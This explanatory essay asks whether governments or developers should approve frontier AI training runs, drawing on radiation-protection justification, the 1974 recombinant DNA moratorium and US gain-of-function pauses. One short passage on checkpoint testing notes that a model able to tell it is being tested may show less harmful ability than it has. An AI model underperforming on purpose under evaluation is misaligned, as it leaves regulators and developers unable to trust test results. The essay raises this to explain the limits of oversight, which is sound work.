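# Whether governments or developers should decide that a frontier AI model may be built

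## How a frontier model is built and where the process can be stopped

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A single model can write software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. Few companies can afford to develop one from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The abilities that make these models useful also make them risky. For example, a model that writes good code can help someone write malware. Governments, developers and researchers disagree about who should decide whether a company may build a particular model.

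When a company has designed a new model, reserved a data centre and set a date for the training run, someone must be able to approve or refuse the run. That might be the chief executive, the board, a government agency or a legislature. Engineers call a decision like this, made at a fixed point in a project, a go/no-go decision. For a frontier model, such decisions can be made before training, before the company's own staff start using the model, and before release. The effect of a refusal depends on when it comes.

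### From the plan to the release

Developers start by planning the model and buying compute, the computing power used for training. Engineers choose the model's design, collect and clean the training data, and decide how large the training run will be. Whether they own their data centres or rent capacity, companies can calculate the amount of computation beforehand. They can also estimate the model's performance from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier models that relate performance to compute and data. Outsiders may also be able to detect a large run in advance. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the customers for such runs as large, identifiable companies that commit to long jobs, so the firms that rent out compute could keep records of them and enforce rules on them. Stopping a project at this stage is comparatively inexpensive because no model exists yet and the chips reserved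 for it can be used for another project.

Before training, developers can filter the data so that the model never learns from, for instance, texts with dangerous technical knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this filtering as currently the safeguard that is hardest to remove after release. It has to be done at this stage, because a developer who later regrets the choice of data must train again or try to make the model "unlearn" what it picked up, and reliable methods for unlearning are still a research goal.

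The next stage is pre-training, the first and largest training run. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm corrects the model's errors by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections and so determine what it does. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer can stop at any moment. It loses the money and chip time already spent, but the partly trained model is a file that it can delete, store or train further.

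During a training run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights that can each be tested as a working model. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a US licensing agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of aircraft, which would use these checkpoints to oversee training. Before the run, the developer would forecast the model's score at each checkpoint and give a tolerance range. If a score fell outside the range, the developer would have to revise the forecast. If the developer then expected much greater abilities, security around the run would have to increase, and in an extreme case the regulator could force a pause. The proposal gives the example of a model that matches the best existing systems only a third of the way through training.

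A model that can tell it is being tested at a checkpoint may show less harmful ability than it has. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* lists tests that still work on such models among its research priorities. A checkpoint test that finds harmful ability is therefore stronger evidence than one that finds none.

Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge, which developers then refine in post-training. They train it on chosen examples from one field, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the others, and they alternate this with tests until the model meets their specification. They also add many safeguards at this stage, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests more often, and put others around the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs. If the result disappoints, the company can restart post-training from the base model,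 which takes far less computing than repeating the whole run. But the base model remains on the company's servers without those safeguards, and someone can also post-train it to be more dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, so a base model that seemed harmless may become considerably more capable within months.

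Internal deployment is the developer's own use of a model before or without public release. Staff may connect it to the company's code and let it work there. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) observes that this early use, together with small trials and paid testers, blurs the line between developing a model and deploying it. It adds that a company may never intend a wide release and may use the model to create intellectual property that it then sells in other forms. Regulators can easily miss internal use because, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, it produces none of the publicly observable signals that a release does, so officials cannot establish for themselves which internal systems exist or what the company uses them for. The company can cut off its staff's access to the model at any time, but it cannot so easily withdraw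 the work the model has already done, which may be part of its software. *Certified Safe* also warns that thieves can steal a model before anyone has put it to use, and that even large investments in security may not stop the best-resourced ones, such as states.

Release takes two main forms. In a hosted (or closed) release, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and users reach the model through a website or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The developer can tighten a filter, close an account or switch the model off. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person got access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, and it disabled the models for everyone (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced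 AI Models*, 2026).

Some effects of releasing a hosted model remain after it is switched off. Other companies can acquire part of its ability without seeing its weights by using distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They can keep using any outputs they collected before the switch-off.

An open-weight release is different because the developer publishes the model's weights, which anyone can download, copy, share and run on their own machines. Requests on those machines don't pass through the developer's servers, so the developer cannot tighten filters, close accounts or shut the model down. Removing the weights from the original website stops new downloads there but doesn't affect existing copies. Anyone with a copy can also train it further, including for harmful purposes, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes the safeguards on such models as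 relatively easy to remove. The developer can publish a safer successor but cannot make anyone switch to it. The decision to release the weights is therefore the last effective go/no-go decision anyone can make about the model.

In practice, the stages overlap more than this order suggests, and developers keep updating a hosted model after its release, so the model in use becomes less like the one they tested. Even so, a decision-maker who acts before training can still prevent everything but has only forecasts to go on, while one who waits until users have shown what the model does has good evidence but can prevent less.

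### Whether a model may exist, and which safeguards it must have

Arguments about a training run tend to mix the question of whether the model should exist at all with the question of how to make it safer if it does. Radiation protection has separate terms for these. Justification is deciding whether an activity should exist, based on whether it does more good than harm, and optimization is reducing the risk of an already accepted activity as far as is reasonable given cost and benefit.

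Suppose a model is very good at finding security holes in software. A committee that discusses who should have access to it, which requests to block and how to guard the weights is optimizing, and has already accepted the model, perhaps without noticing. To decide whether the model is justified, the committee would have to ask whether people are better off with the model and its safeguards than without the model. The answer could be no even with excellent safeguards, or yes with mediocre ones.

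The two questions are easy to confuse because the same tests help answer both. Under the scheme of Anderljung and colleagues, a risk assessment determines how a developer may deploy a model, with outcomes ranging from unrestricted release, through release with various safeguards, to no release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar structure in general risk management, where risk evaluation compares a risk with criteria fixed in advance and mitigation then reduces it until it is acceptable. A developer following this process can keep adding safeguards without ever formally considering whether to drop the project. Acceptable risk is also a narrower test than justification, which needs some account of the benefits, because a model might carry little risk and still not be worth having.

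Most technical work on frontier safety addresses the safeguards question. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes defence in depth, in which developers combine protections in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release, so that the failure of one does less damage. By lowering the expected harm, these layers can change whether building a model is justified, but somebody still has to decide whether it is.

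If an authority refuses a model's release, the company still holds the weights, and its staff can go on using them unless the refusal covers internal deployment. To keep the model from existing, someone has to refuse the training run, stop it early or order the company to delete the trained model.

### The forms that authority can take

The lightest form of government oversight is notification. The developer must tell an authority about a model but doesn't need to wait for consent, so training goes ahead unless officials intervene.

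A permit (or licence) reverses that default, because the activity may not start until the authority consents. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) distinguishes three points at which a government could require one: training, the release of weights, and access through an API. Medicines are a familiar example of products that need a permit before sale. Permits during development are rarer, but Anderljung and colleagues cite experimental aircraft in the US, which need a special certificate before testing.

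Permit systems usually place the burden of proof on the applicant. Under the definition in *Certified Safe*, a firm may not market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. A developer could present that evidence in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, so safety cases can be used before training as well as before release.

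Halt power is an authority's power to stop an activity that needed no permit to begin. The developer decides whether to start, and officials must find grounds to intervene. *Certified Safe* argues that a regulator able to order recalls effectively controls release decisions. This slightly overstates the regulator's control. A company that expects a recall will be more cautious about launching, but the regulator still has to notice the problem and act, whereas under a permit system it can withhold consent.

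A ban forbids the activity for everyone it covers, with no way to apply for permission. It can be permanent or, like a moratorium, last until a set date or until a condition is met.

Developers also commit to stopping in some circumstances. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that company policies set conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards are insufficient, and typically schedule tests during training and before and after deployment. Each company writes its own conditions, judges whether it has met them and may later revise its policy. It also chooses which models the policy covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, applies to models that the company has deployed externally and only in some cases to internal ones.

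| Form | Who moves first | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The developer informs the authority, then proceeds | Nobody at the start; the authority if it later objects |
| Permit | The developer applies, then waits | The developer |
| Halt power | The developer starts; the authority may step in | The authority |
| Ban | The lawmaker, before any project starts | Whoever wants the ban lifted |
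| Developer's own commitment | The developer sets its own conditions | The developer's staff, before their own leadership |

Real arrangements can fall between the rows. The AI governance consultant De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, examines a June 2026 US executive order directing officials to design a framework in which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. This resembles notification, since the framework is voluntary on paper. De Mooy argues that government pressure was taking the place of a legal basis, without published criteria or timelines, and a company in that position may find it hard to tell advice from refusal. An arrangement can also change type over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies start by sharing their safety test results,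 and that regulators later gain the power to authorise a high-risk release or require more tests and safeguards before it.

Every form except a total ban needs a rule for which models it covers. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. *Certified Safe* uses 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A regulator can apply a compute threshold to a plan before training starts. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, shown in tests, at which a rule or commitment applies, so no one can apply it until there is at least a checkpoint to test.

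## Radiation protection: the state justifies, the operator optimizes

Radiation protection deals with ionising radiation, which comes from sources such as X-ray machines, reactors and radioactive materials and can cause cancer years after exposure. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an expert body that has published recommendations since 1928, sets out the field's principles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) builds safety standards on them, and many states base their national rules on those standards.

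### Who justifies and who optimizes

ICRP Publication 103 (2007) applies justification to any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation. Whoever decides has to weigh the activity's other risks, costs and benefits too, and radiation may be a small part of the total. ICRP asks only that the net benefit be positive, so an authority can approve a reactor without showing that it is better than a wind farm. ICRP considers the search for the best alternative a task beyond radiation protection authorities.

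In ICRP's system, optimizing means keeping the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their doses as low as reasonably achievable. The best option is not always the one with the lowest dose, since the last small reduction may take far more resources than it is worth. A third principle, dose limits, caps the dose any one worker or member of the public may receive from regulated sources, however much others would benefit.

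ICRP says that governments or national authorities are usually responsible for judging whether a practice is justified, and it expects them to take advice from users and others outside government. In the IAEA's General Safety Requirements Part 3, Requirement 10 obliges the government or regulator to ensure that only justified practices are authorized, as the IAEA's *Justification and optimization* explains. Requirement 11 obliges the licensed operator to optimize protection under rules that the regulator sets and enforces, so operators don't make the final decision on how much protection is enough.

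In radiation protection, a practice is a human activity that adds to people's exposure or makes exposure more likely. The IAEA's *Justification of Practices, Including Non-Medical Human Imaging* (2014) sets out how to judge whether one is justified. The organisation behind the activity, or its industry, submits an assessment of the benefits and harms. Governments decide strategic matters, such as whether to start a nuclear power programme or to X-ray passengers at airports. They can leave routine proposals, such as a new consumer product, to the regulator, which should consult an advisory body whose members represent different interests.

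The IAEA standards rule out some practices in advance, such as adding radioactive substances to food, toys or jewellery, and X-raying people for art or publicity. An applicant cannot win approval by showing that the dose is tiny, because the exemptions for very small sources apply only to justified practices. A brooch coloured with uranium is forbidden even if it harms nobody, because it has no significant benefit.

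In the EU, *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) makes member states responsible for ensuring that new classes or types of practice are justified. A class or type is a general kind of activity, so one decision covers every operator who later does the same thing. Under the UK's *Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004*, nobody may carry out a practice of a new class until a minister, called the Justifying Authority, has found that its benefits to individuals or society outweigh the harm to health. A class is new if nobody lawfully carried it out in the UK before 6 February 2018 and no decision has since approved it. Older practices may continue without a decision.

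Anyone may ask the Justifying Authority to review an existing class when new and important evidence appears about its efficacy or consequences, or about other techniques with the same objective. The authority must also consider a review if it learns of such evidence itself. It can also reconsider a class that earlier failed. If a review finds that a class already in use is not justified, the authority sets a date by which everyone must stop using it.

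### Why the best protection can still leave a loss

In Publication 26, its recommendations of 1977, ICRP expressed the net benefit of an activity as a formula:

B = V − (P + X + Y)

B is the net benefit to society and V is the gross benefit. P is the cost of production without any protection, X is the cost of protection, and Y is the cost of the harm that remains despite that protection. These costs are social as well as economic.

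A later ICRP report (1983) shows how to estimate Y. The collective dose, S, is the sum of everyone's doses, measured in person-sieverts. The decision-maker chooses an amount of money, α, to represent the harm of one person-sievert. When individual doses are small, Y is roughly α times S, because ICRP assumes, for protection purposes, that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose.

Suppose a company wants to sell an industrial device containing a radioactive source. Over the product's lifetime, V is £10 million and P is £7 million, and the authority has set α at £50,000. The company can choose among five thicknesses of shielding. Money is in millions of pounds.

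| Shielding | Protection cost X | Collective dose S (person-sieverts) | Harm Y | X + Y | Net benefit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 180 | 9.0 | 9.0 | −6.0 |
| Thin | 1.0 | 100 | 5.0 | 6.0 | −3.0 |
| Medium | 2.0 | 50 | 2.5 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Thick | 4.0 | 30 | 1.5 | 5.5 | −2.5 |
| Very thick | 7.0 | 20 | 1.0 | 8.0 | −5.0 |

Going from thin to medium shielding costs £1 million and prevents £2.5 million of harm, so it is worth doing. Going from medium to thick costs £2 million and prevents only £1 million of harm. Medium shielding is therefore the optimized choice, because it gives the lowest total of shielding cost and harm (X + Y). But making the device with medium shielding still leaves society £1.5 million worse off than not making it.

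An engineer could have found the medium row without knowing V or P, because neither changes with the shielding. This makes optimization manageable, but it also means the engineer can do it perfectly without seeing the figures that show a loss, so optimization cannot settle whether the device should exist.

Justification depends more strongly on optimization than optimization does on justification. If V were £12 million, B would be £0.5 million with medium shielding and negative in every other row. An authority deciding whether to allow the device would then need to know how good the protection could be and to make its approval conditional on that protection. The IAEA therefore treats how far protection can be optimized as one of the inputs to justification.

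ICRP's 1983 report adds that the level of protection sometimes changes the gross benefit, V, for example when a lower dose to a patient makes an X-ray image less useful. V then no longer drops out of the comparison, and whoever chooses the protection also decides how much benefit to give up.

### One UK decision, from application to site licence

In July 2024 the Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, applied to the UK government for a justification decision on a small modular reactor designed by Rolls-Royce SMR. Such reactors have a smaller output than conventional ones, and factories could make their parts in standard units. The environment secretary has been the Justifying Authority for nuclear power since 2020. *Justification decision on the Rolls Royce SMR*, from the environment department (Defra), gives the minister's reasons.

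Defra first had to decide whether the reactor belonged to a new class. A public consultation in late 2025 drew 50 responses, and about a fifth of respondents thought the reactor did not, many of them citing its similarity to existing pressurised water reactors. Defra decided that it did, because no small modular reactor operates in the UK and the design differs from the large reactors already approved. The class it defined covers only power generation in a particular type of water-cooled reactor "currently known as the RR SMR", but does not limit the number of units or restrict them to one site.

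The minister then weighed low-carbon electricity, security of supply and up to 3,000 jobs on site at peak construction against radiation, waste, environmental damage and the chance of an accident. The design was unfinished, so Defra worked with upper bounds. It expected the most exposed member of the public to receive less than 0.3 millisieverts a year, compared with an average of 2.6 millisieverts from all sources, mostly natural. It admitted that it could not fully quantify the effects of an accident. It did not calculate a value for B, but described the climate benefit as significant and the potential harm to health as very limited.

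The approval came in March 2026 (Kraev, 2026, *UK Government Grants Nuclear Justification For Rolls-Royce SMR Design*). Defra had planned to consult the public again on its proposed decision but dropped the plan because it thought the evidence was clear enough. A decision that approves a new class must also be made as regulations, which both Houses of Parliament have to approve. The draft *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* went to Parliament in June.

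To build a reactor, a developer still needs environmental permits and a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which examines the safety case, the organisation and its emergency plans, and can halt work later. According to *Rolls-Royce SMR receives positive justification decision*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, a developer is likely to apply for the licence only at a late stage of the regulator's separate assessment of the design. After approving the class, the state therefore makes further decisions about a particular operator at a particular site.

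The Nuclear Regulatory Review, which the UK government commissioned, proposed in Recommendation 35 that planning permission, a site licence or the second stage of the design assessment should automatically count as justification. This would save time, but it would also mean that an official checking a design for safety could settle by default whether the country wants that kind of reactor.

### Where doctors decide

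In medicine, ICRP leaves the justification of exposures more often to the profession than to government, and makes the medical practitioner responsible for justifying a particular procedure. PrISMA's *The concepts of justification and optimisation*, a report by an EU-funded consortium, describes three levels of justification. The first is that radiation belongs in medicine at all, which regulators and doctors take for granted. At the second, health authorities and professional bodies judge a type of procedure, such as a scan for a certain condition. At the third, the practitioner decides for the individual patient, in consultation with the referring doctor. A scan may be justified for one patient but not for another with the same illness.

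Under Article 55 of the EU directive, the benefit of a medical exposure must outweigh the harm to the patient, and the decision must take into account alternatives that use less radiation or none. Dose limits don't apply to patients, because the dose has to be whatever the diagnosis or treatment needs. Publication 26 gave the underlying reason, that the person who receives the dose also receives the benefit. The doctor, unlike ministry officials, knows that person's condition.

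### Why governments decide in the other cases

Radiation experts can estimate a dose and the resulting risk of cancer, but outside medicine, deciding whether a practice is justified also takes knowledge they don't have. The IAEA points out that a regulator is unlikely to be especially competent to judge benefits to society, so its judgements may reflect the personal views of whoever is deciding. The IAEA recommends consultation in proportion to the importance of the practice. This argument shows only that radiation experts should not decide alone, and it could equally support having a panel of economists decide.

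The stronger reason for involving the state is that the people who gain from a practice are often not the people exposed to it. Suppose the company in the shielded device example collects the whole £10 million of benefit. With medium shielding, it pays £9 million for production and protection and earns £1 million, while workers, neighbours and users bear £2.5 million of harm. Economists call this an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people outside it. Without regulation, the company would skip the shielding and earn £3 million. A regulator with power only over safeguards could force it to install the medium shielding, but the company would still have a reason to sell the device. The company has no incentive to count Y against the whole project, so somebody else has to.

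A government could instead make the company pay for the harm. If the company had to pay the £2.5 million, it would lose £1.5 million and choose to abandon the product. UK nuclear law partly does this. Operators must compensate victims of specified accidents regardless of fault, and must hold insurance or similar cover. But the payments can't exceed what the company and its insurers have, and Defra cites an estimate that a large nuclear accident in the UK could cost tens of billions of pounds. Liability also works badly when victims can't prove the cause, as with a cancer that appears decades after a small dose of radiation.

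The individual limits address the same problem by protecting each person exposed. ICRP regarded weighing total benefits against total costs as legitimate only if the harm to each individual stays at an acceptable level. *Ethical foundations of the system of radiological protection* (Cho, Cantone et al., 2018) connects these limits with justice, meaning a fair distribution of advantages and disadvantages. It adds that decision-makers should answer to everyone their decisions are likely to affect.

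Governments, however, have interests of their own. The UK allocated £2.6 billion to its small reactor programme in 2025, according to the UK Government's *Great British Energy Nuclear and Rolls-Royce SMR sign contract*, and Defra then judged whether the reactor was justified. The 2004 regulations require the Justifying Authority to be functionally separate from anyone who promotes or uses the practice. This keeps the decision away from the officials running the programme, but the ministers responsible for each still sit in the same government.

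Experts also have not settled how justification should work. The IAEA found that some states had never formally justified certain uses of X-rays on people outside medicine. ICRP's *Application of the Principle of Justification* lists questions that one of its task groups is still working on, such as who is responsible for the final decision and how to balance individual rights against the common good.

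### The same reasons applied to frontier AI

Both reasons for having the state decide apply to frontier models. An engineer who tests whether a model can find security holes has no special insight into the value of cheaper software or the harm of losing a job. The developer also collects the subscription revenue, while a hospital can lose its records to malware written with the model even if it never paid for the model. The medical exception does little to support leaving the decision to developers. They know their models better than any ministry does, as a doctor knows the patient, but most of the people at risk are not their customers. The exception fits better when a company decides whether to use an already available model on its own accounts, at its own risk.

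An authority would find it harder to weigh benefits against harms for AI than for the small reactor. Defra could rely on the UK's legal target of net zero emissions by 2050, which Parliament had already set. Nobody has set a comparable aim for AI, and people disagree about whether automating a job is a benefit or a harm. This supports leaving the decision to politics, because a company has no mandate to settle such a dispute for everyone else. The lack of an agreed aim also gives officials wide discretion, which worried the IAEA. An authority could still use the IAEA's safeguards against personal preference, because an advisory body can set criteria in advance and the authority can publish its reasons even when people disagree about the size of the benefit.

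AI also has no equivalent of the sievert. Training compute measures an input, and two models trained with equal compute can differ greatly in ability. Test scores measure ability, but the harm also depends on who uses the model and how well their targets defend themselves. An authority therefore can't calculate Y as a price times a dose, or set an annual limit for each person. This matters most for optimization, because without Y nobody can identify the medium row in the table. Justification depends less on a unit, and the reactor decision was made without calculating B. Still, Defra could call the harm very limited because it had upper bounds on the doses, and no one can yet give a similar bound for a new frontier model.

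Safeguards on a model also tend to reduce its benefit. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will block some vaccine researchers too. ICRP's 1983 report treats cases where V depends on the level of protection as exceptions, but with AI they are common. A developer that decides how strict to make its filters is judging how much the model's uses are worth to other people. The developer would therefore still make such judgements if the state were responsible for justification and the developer only for optimization.

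Severe but unlikely harms cause a different problem. ICRP defines detriment as an expected value, with each harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a model brings £5 billion of benefit after all its other costs, but might also cause a catastrophe costing £1 trillion. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, the expected loss is £1 billion and B is £4 billion, so the model is worth having. If it is 5%, the expected loss is £50 billion and B is −£45 billion. B changes sign at 0.5%. Serious people could hold any of these estimates, so the outcome depends on one disputed number. Defra was in a better position, because pressurised water reactors have thousands of reactor-years of operating experience. A new model has no such record, and it may have abilities that no earlier model had.

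Tail risk still strengthens the argument against leaving the decision to the developer. No company could pay £1 trillion in compensation, so liability would not make it take the whole loss into account. Tail risk is also an argument against leaving the decision to a single national government, because a catastrophe could spread far beyond its borders. The IAEA already asks states to cooperate on practices with an international dimension, such as radioactive consumer goods that cross borders, but each state makes its own decision.

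Another difference is that radiation authorities judge uses. The IAEA standards leave room for X-rays in airport security, rule them out for detecting theft and assume their use in medicine, although the machines may be similar. The same frontier model can write payroll software and help a fraudster. An authority could justify individual uses, which would copy the radiation system most closely, but the model would exist in any case and the forbidden uses would have to be policed. Or it could judge the model as a whole, which would mean estimating the benefits and harms of all its uses, including those nobody has thought of yet. It would also have to decide whether to judge models one at a time or by class.

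Finally, the reactor took about twenty months to go from application to ministerial approval, and Parliament's part came after that. A developer may have replaced a frontier model by then. Post-training can also add abilities to a model after the authority has approved it, whereas a reactor keeps its approved design. The UK's rule for reopening decisions suits a field where important new evidence is occasional. An AI developer could produce such evidence with every major round of post-training, so an authority would need approvals that expire, or tests that automatically trigger a review. The minister can also set a date by which operators must end an unjustified practice. A reactor's operator can comply, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw the copies other people hold.

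## Recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research: scientists' moratorium and government pause

When biologists learned in the early 1970s to combine the genes of different species, no official had to decide first whether they should. In the UK, by contrast, the Justifying Authority makes that decision for a new use of radiation. Two halts to biological research followed, neither based on a law. The researchers themselves called the first, and four decades later the US government halted a line of work on dangerous viruses by withholding its own funding.

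### The letter of July 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that a scientist has made by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early experiments, biologists usually put the new piece into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply, and grew it in *E. coli*. This bacterium lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, so a dangerous gene might spread beyond the laboratory. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the problem, and the biochemist Paul Berg chaired a committee on it. According to Time's *Doomsday*, other scientists were asking for plasmids to do the same type of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up two years earlier.

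Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists worldwide to join them in deferring two types of experiment. The first was building plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, where those bacteria did not already have it. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. For experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, they asked only for careful thought beforehand. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funds most public medical research, to appoint a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. Finally, they called for an international meeting early in 1975.

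Berg's committee admitted that it had little experimental data and was acting on a potential risk. It also accepted that scientists would have to postpone or perhaps abandon some worthwhile experiments. Several members were giving up work of their own, and the letter's references include unpublished results from three of them.

The letter had no legal force. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed. Nobody inspected laboratories for the committee, so this can only mean that no breach became known.

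### Asilomar matched containment to risk

In February 1975 about 150 scientists from several countries, along with some lawyers, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause and, if so, how to continue the work safely. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most of the work should go ahead, provided that the containment matched the estimated risk, and it set out four levels of containment. Precautions would be strictest at the start, and scientists would revise them as they learned more.

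| Level of risk | Experiments it was meant for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be very small, as when the bacteria already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations that should not make the host organism more harmful or infections harder to treat | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
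| Moderate | A real chance of creating a dangerous organism, as with DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, hosts that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Possible severe harm to staff or the public | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested hosts |

Participants realised at the meeting that they could supplement walls and filters by engineering bacteria and plasmids that barely multiply outside a laboratory, which might make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. They agreed to share these bacteria and plasmids freely.

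The conference also deferred some experiments because no existing laboratory or host was safe enough for them. Scientists were not to clone DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or DNA containing toxin genes. They were also not to grow more than ten litres of any culture whose recombinant DNA could make a product harmful to people, animals or plants.

In the terms of radiation protection, Asilomar was almost entirely about optimization. The participants assumed the research was worth doing. Even the deferred experiments would become acceptable once somebody built a safer laboratory or a weaker bacterium. Nobody at Asilomar listed experiments that were safe enough but pointless, like the uranium-coloured brooch, or too dangerous for what scientists could learn from them.

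The agenda was narrow in other ways. The summary statement deals with biohazards, meaning infection and the spread of organisms. It warns that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture may cause serious problems in the longer term, and recommends more research before such use begins. It does not mention weapons, altering human genes, or who would own the results.

NIH issued its guidelines in 1976, modeled on the Asilomar meeting's containment rules, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*. The guidelines gave the voluntary arrangement some force because institutions that take NIH money must follow them. The current version requires a university to register a biosafety committee with NIH and report significant accidents within thirty days (NIH, 2026). Some people did not want to leave the matter to NIH and its grantees, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts,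 had a board of citizens examine the research.

In August 2026, NIH published a draft policy to replace the guidelines. It would cover all biohazards, including unmodified disease agents, but would still apply only to institutions that NIH supports. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) gave the public until 19 October to respond.

### The bird flu experiments and the funding pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent a new or stronger ability. Much of it is harmless, but some experiments make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. Virologists do these to learn which mutations to watch for in nature and to prepare vaccines. In 2012 two groups caused an outcry by making the bird flu virus H5N1 able to pass between ferrets through the air. In response, flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for a year, according to Akst in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function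 Research*.

The U.S. government imposed the next halt after a series of safety incidents in federal laboratories. On 17 October 2014 it paused new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air (U.S. government, 2014). Scientists could still study natural strains, isolated genes and computer models.

The government had less control over work already under way. It stopped projects it funded by contract but could only ask scientists funded by grants to pause, as the U.S. government (2014) explained in a set of answers that November. It also asked laboratories without federal funding to pause.

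NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause and asked their leaders to check whether they did. The final number was 21, of which ten later received exemptions, five on influenza and five on MERS, according to New York Times figures that The Blaze (2017) cited. The head of a funding agency could grant an exemption if the work was urgently needed for public health or national security.

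The exemptions followed complaints that the pause covered research it should not have. In GBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014), the MERS researcher Matthew Frieman called it potentially the worst time for such a pause, with new cases appearing every week. The flu researcher Stacey Schultz-Cherry had received an order that also covered surveillance of circulating flu viruses. The government said in its November answers that surveillance should generally continue.

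The pause was supposed to last less than a year but lasted more than three. It was to end when the government adopted a new policy, after a federal advisory board on biosecurity had weighed the risks and benefits and the National Academies had held public meetings. By the time it ended, NIH director Francis Collins thought the eleven projects without exemptions were "probably obsolete", according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

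### From case-by-case review to a ban

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, issued the framework that ended the pause in December 2017. The framework was broader than the pause in one respect, because it covered any pathogen that could cause a pandemic. According to BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017), an independent panel had to assess the safety, benefits, risks and ethics of a proposal to enhance such a pathogen before HHS considered it. The benefits had to justify the risks.

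This was justification in the radiation sense, applied to one project at a time. It was stricter than ICRP's version in one way, because scientists had to show that no safer method could answer their question equally well. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch objected in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* (2017), republished from the news outlet STAT, that only dangerous experiments can answer some questions, so the most dangerous proposals could pass this test most easily. He was right about that test on its own, but a panel could still reject such a proposal if it judged that the answer wasn't worth the danger. That decision depended on how the panel valued knowledge against a small chance of a pandemic.

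In 2024 the US government combined its rules on risky biology into one policy, due to take effect in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. That month President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy. The White House missed its deadline for the new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

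The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026 and prohibits federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Research falls into this category if it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one, and is also capable of causing serious harm to society. A new independent body must review research that only might produce one of these outcomes, to check that it isn't prohibited. The policy also bars federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern.

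In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research. The policy reads as a judgement about a whole class of research, since it states that in clear cases the benefits do not outweigh the risks and nobody should do the work anywhere. Under a footnote, however, officials should weigh any potential contribution to vaccines or treatments against the possible harm to society. Because that harm is part of the definition of "dangerous" research, officials must still weigh benefits and harms project by project to decide whether the prohibition applies.

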